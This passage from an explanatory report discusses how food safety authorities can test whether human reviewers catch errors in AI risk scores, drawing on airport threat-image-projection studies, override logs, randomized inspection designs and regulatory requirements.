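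Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million such images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79 percent of the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake threats had almost one and a half times the odds of finding a real item, which would raise the detection rate from 79 percent to about 85. Performance on fake threats therefore reflects performance on real ones, though not perfectly.

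Each screener needed about 100 images for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from chance. The researchers confirmed that a standard formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

r₂ = k r₁ / (1 + (k − 1) r₁)

If food reviewers varied as much as these screeners, a test with 40 cases (k = 0.4) would have a reliability of only 0.48. An authority could combine 40 cases from each reviewer to assess the whole team, but it shouldn't use them to rank or discipline individuals. The number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 also doubled over the four years, from 93 to 189, as screeners found more of the fake threats and their scores moved closer together, though some may have come to recognise the images.

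Planted cases can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, and about a third of the images showed a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the software had placed the threat among loose items in a tray (65 percent) than in a bag (8 percent). An experienced port reviewer might likewise spot a planted case because it shows a familiar importer shipping something it never sells.

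Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people search better when there is more to find. This helps reviewers catch errors during the test, but their scores may be higher than their performance would be without it.

### Visiting both sides of a swap

A log of overrides is much more useful when the authority knows what happened at both the business the officer dropped and the one she added. Normally nobody visits the dropped businesses, so the authority has to visit some of them anyway to find out.

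If the officer swaps 40 businesses, her list and the model's still have 160 in common. The authority visits those 160, a random 20 of the 40 she dropped and a random 20 of the 40 she added. This uses the normal 200 visits. The officer's effect on the share of visits that find a violation is

δ = α × (share in violation among added − share in violation among dropped)

where α is the part of the list she changed, here 40/200 or 0.2. If five of the 20 added businesses and three of the 20 dropped ones are in violation, δ is 0.2 × 0.10, or two percentage points. Her full list would have found about four more violators than the model's. But with so few visits, the true effect could be anywhere from about six fewer to 14 more. To detect a difference between 15 and 25 percent reliably, the authority would need about 250 visits of each kind, which means combining a dozen such rounds.

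Potash (2017), in *Randomization Bias in Field Trials to Evaluate Targeting Methods*, developed this kind of sampling for inspections of lead hazards in Chicago homes. He showed that it avoids a bias in the more obvious trial design, which divides the district at random and lets the model choose which businesses to inspect in one half and the officer in the other. The bias arises because the 100 riskiest businesses in half a district can include some that would not be among the 200 riskiest in the whole district. It was small in his simulation, an overestimate of 3 percent, but he advised the city's health department to use his design.

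The main weakness is that the officer's best overrides may be too urgent to be followed or ignored at random. If a customer has reported rats, an inspector should go at once. Leaving such cases out of the comparison understates the officer's usefulness, so the authority should report them separately.

An analyst can use the reasons in the log to compare the results of overrides based on a recent complaint with those based on a general impression, and the department can encourage the kind that works. On the *Human review* page of its audit toolkit, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends logging overrides with reasons.

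### A trial that would test explanations

To find out whether the officer would have done better without the score, or without the reasons for it, an authority has to go beyond these measurements and compare four ways of choosing visits: the model alone, the officer alone, the officer with the score, and the officer with the score and its reasons.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Officer with score, against officer alone | The effect of the score |
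| Officer with score and reasons, against officer with score | The effect of the explanation |
| Officer with score and reasons, against model alone | Whether the officer adds anything |

The authority could randomly assign the methods to planning periods, so that each officer uses all three methods that involve an officer. Every method gets the same number of visits, and the inspectors don't know which method chose each business. The outcome is the number of violators found. This matches the purpose that Amarasinghe and colleagues give for explaining individual scores to officers, which is to help them recognise unreliable predictions and so produce a better list.

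To distinguish a 30 percent yield from a 35 percent one, such a trial would need almost 1,400 visits for each method, or about 5,500 in total. The district would take 27 years to make that many visits, so about 27 districts would have to take part to finish in one year. The trial would need even more visits if results from the same officer tend to be alike.

An authority can test explanations more cheaply by planting errors in AI outputs and having officers review them using old files. If explanations raise the share of errors that officers catch from 60 to 70 percent, about 350 planted errors with explanations and 350 without would be enough to detect the increase. Twenty officers could review them all if each took 18 of each kind. Mixing in correct outputs would show whether explanations also make officers reject good advice. The result would apply only to errors that are visible on paper,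 because officers working from old files can't telephone a business or look into its refrigerator.

### Who has to run such tests?

Few rules require food authorities to test whether their reviewers catch errors. OMB's monitoring duty doesn't apply to the FDA's tools as long as HHS classifies none of them as high-impact, and the AI Act's duties probably don't cover a restaurant risk score. The ICO asks for a test plan that states the sample size and the error rate the organisation will tolerate, but its toolkit is about personal data, so it may not apply to the many food businesses that are companies. The toolkit mentions giving reviewers deliberately misleading information, which it calls "mystery shopping", only as an option.

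American auditors have mostly asked more basic questions. The FDA's 2013 review of PREDICT, the system that GAO later audited, led to 24 recommendations. According to Agri-Pulse (2016), the agency said that by May 2016 it had carried out 15 fully, six partly and three not at all. GAO's *Imported Seafood Safety* found that the FDA had not assessed whether its seafood import alerts, which let staff detain goods without examining them, were achieving their food safety purpose.

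Among the food authorities with a working model, Taiwan's inspectorate comes closest to continuous testing because it reserves 2 percent of batches for random sampling. In Britain, participants in a Food Standards Agency Science Council workshop suggested that inspectors check an abattoir camera's decisions for at least six months, long enough to include rare diseases, and that monitoring continue after launch. To avoid automation bias, those inspectors should record their own findings before they see the camera's.

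### Scarce staff and wary reviewers

In the EU, an authority can do random checks without adding visits. The law already requires it to check low-scoring businesses regularly, so it can draw lots to decide which of them to visit first. This weakens the objection that a manager may raise to sending inspectors who are already behind on their visits to businesses that are probably clean. The residue plans suggest that a small share of random checks can be enough to maintain a comparison. In 2024, random samples made up less than 4 percent of the samples under the two domestic plans.

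Planted errors may make reviewers feel that their employer is trying to catch them out. At many European airports, screeners with low scores must take extra training and pass a test before they return to work, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. This gives screeners a reason to look for signs of a fake image instead of a weapon. A food authority can reduce this risk by announcing the tests beforehand and using the results to improve workloads and screens. Reviewers may welcome the feedback, since most of them rarely learn whether they were right.

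### When inspectors disagree

The hardest objection to answer is that all the field measurements rely on inspectors' records being correct. If inspectors record 80 percent of the violations they could have found, five recorded violators in 100 random visits imply about 50 among the 800 businesses; if they record half, the figure is about 80. Chicago's experience suggests that the comparison of added and dropped businesses can also give a wrong result if a strict inspector happens to visit most of the added ones.

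Assigning inspectors to visits by lottery prevents differences in their strictness from favouring one group of businesses, but it doesn't show how many violations all the inspectors miss. To estimate that, an authority can send two inspectors to some kitchens together and have each write a report without consulting the other. Participants in the Science Council workshop similarly wanted AI compared with several auditors, because two auditors may reach different conclusions about the same factory. Measurements such as refrigerator temperatures and laboratory results leave less room for disagreement. An authority could use them as a second outcome in each test, and give less weight to any difference between reviewers that appears only in the inspectors' written judgements.
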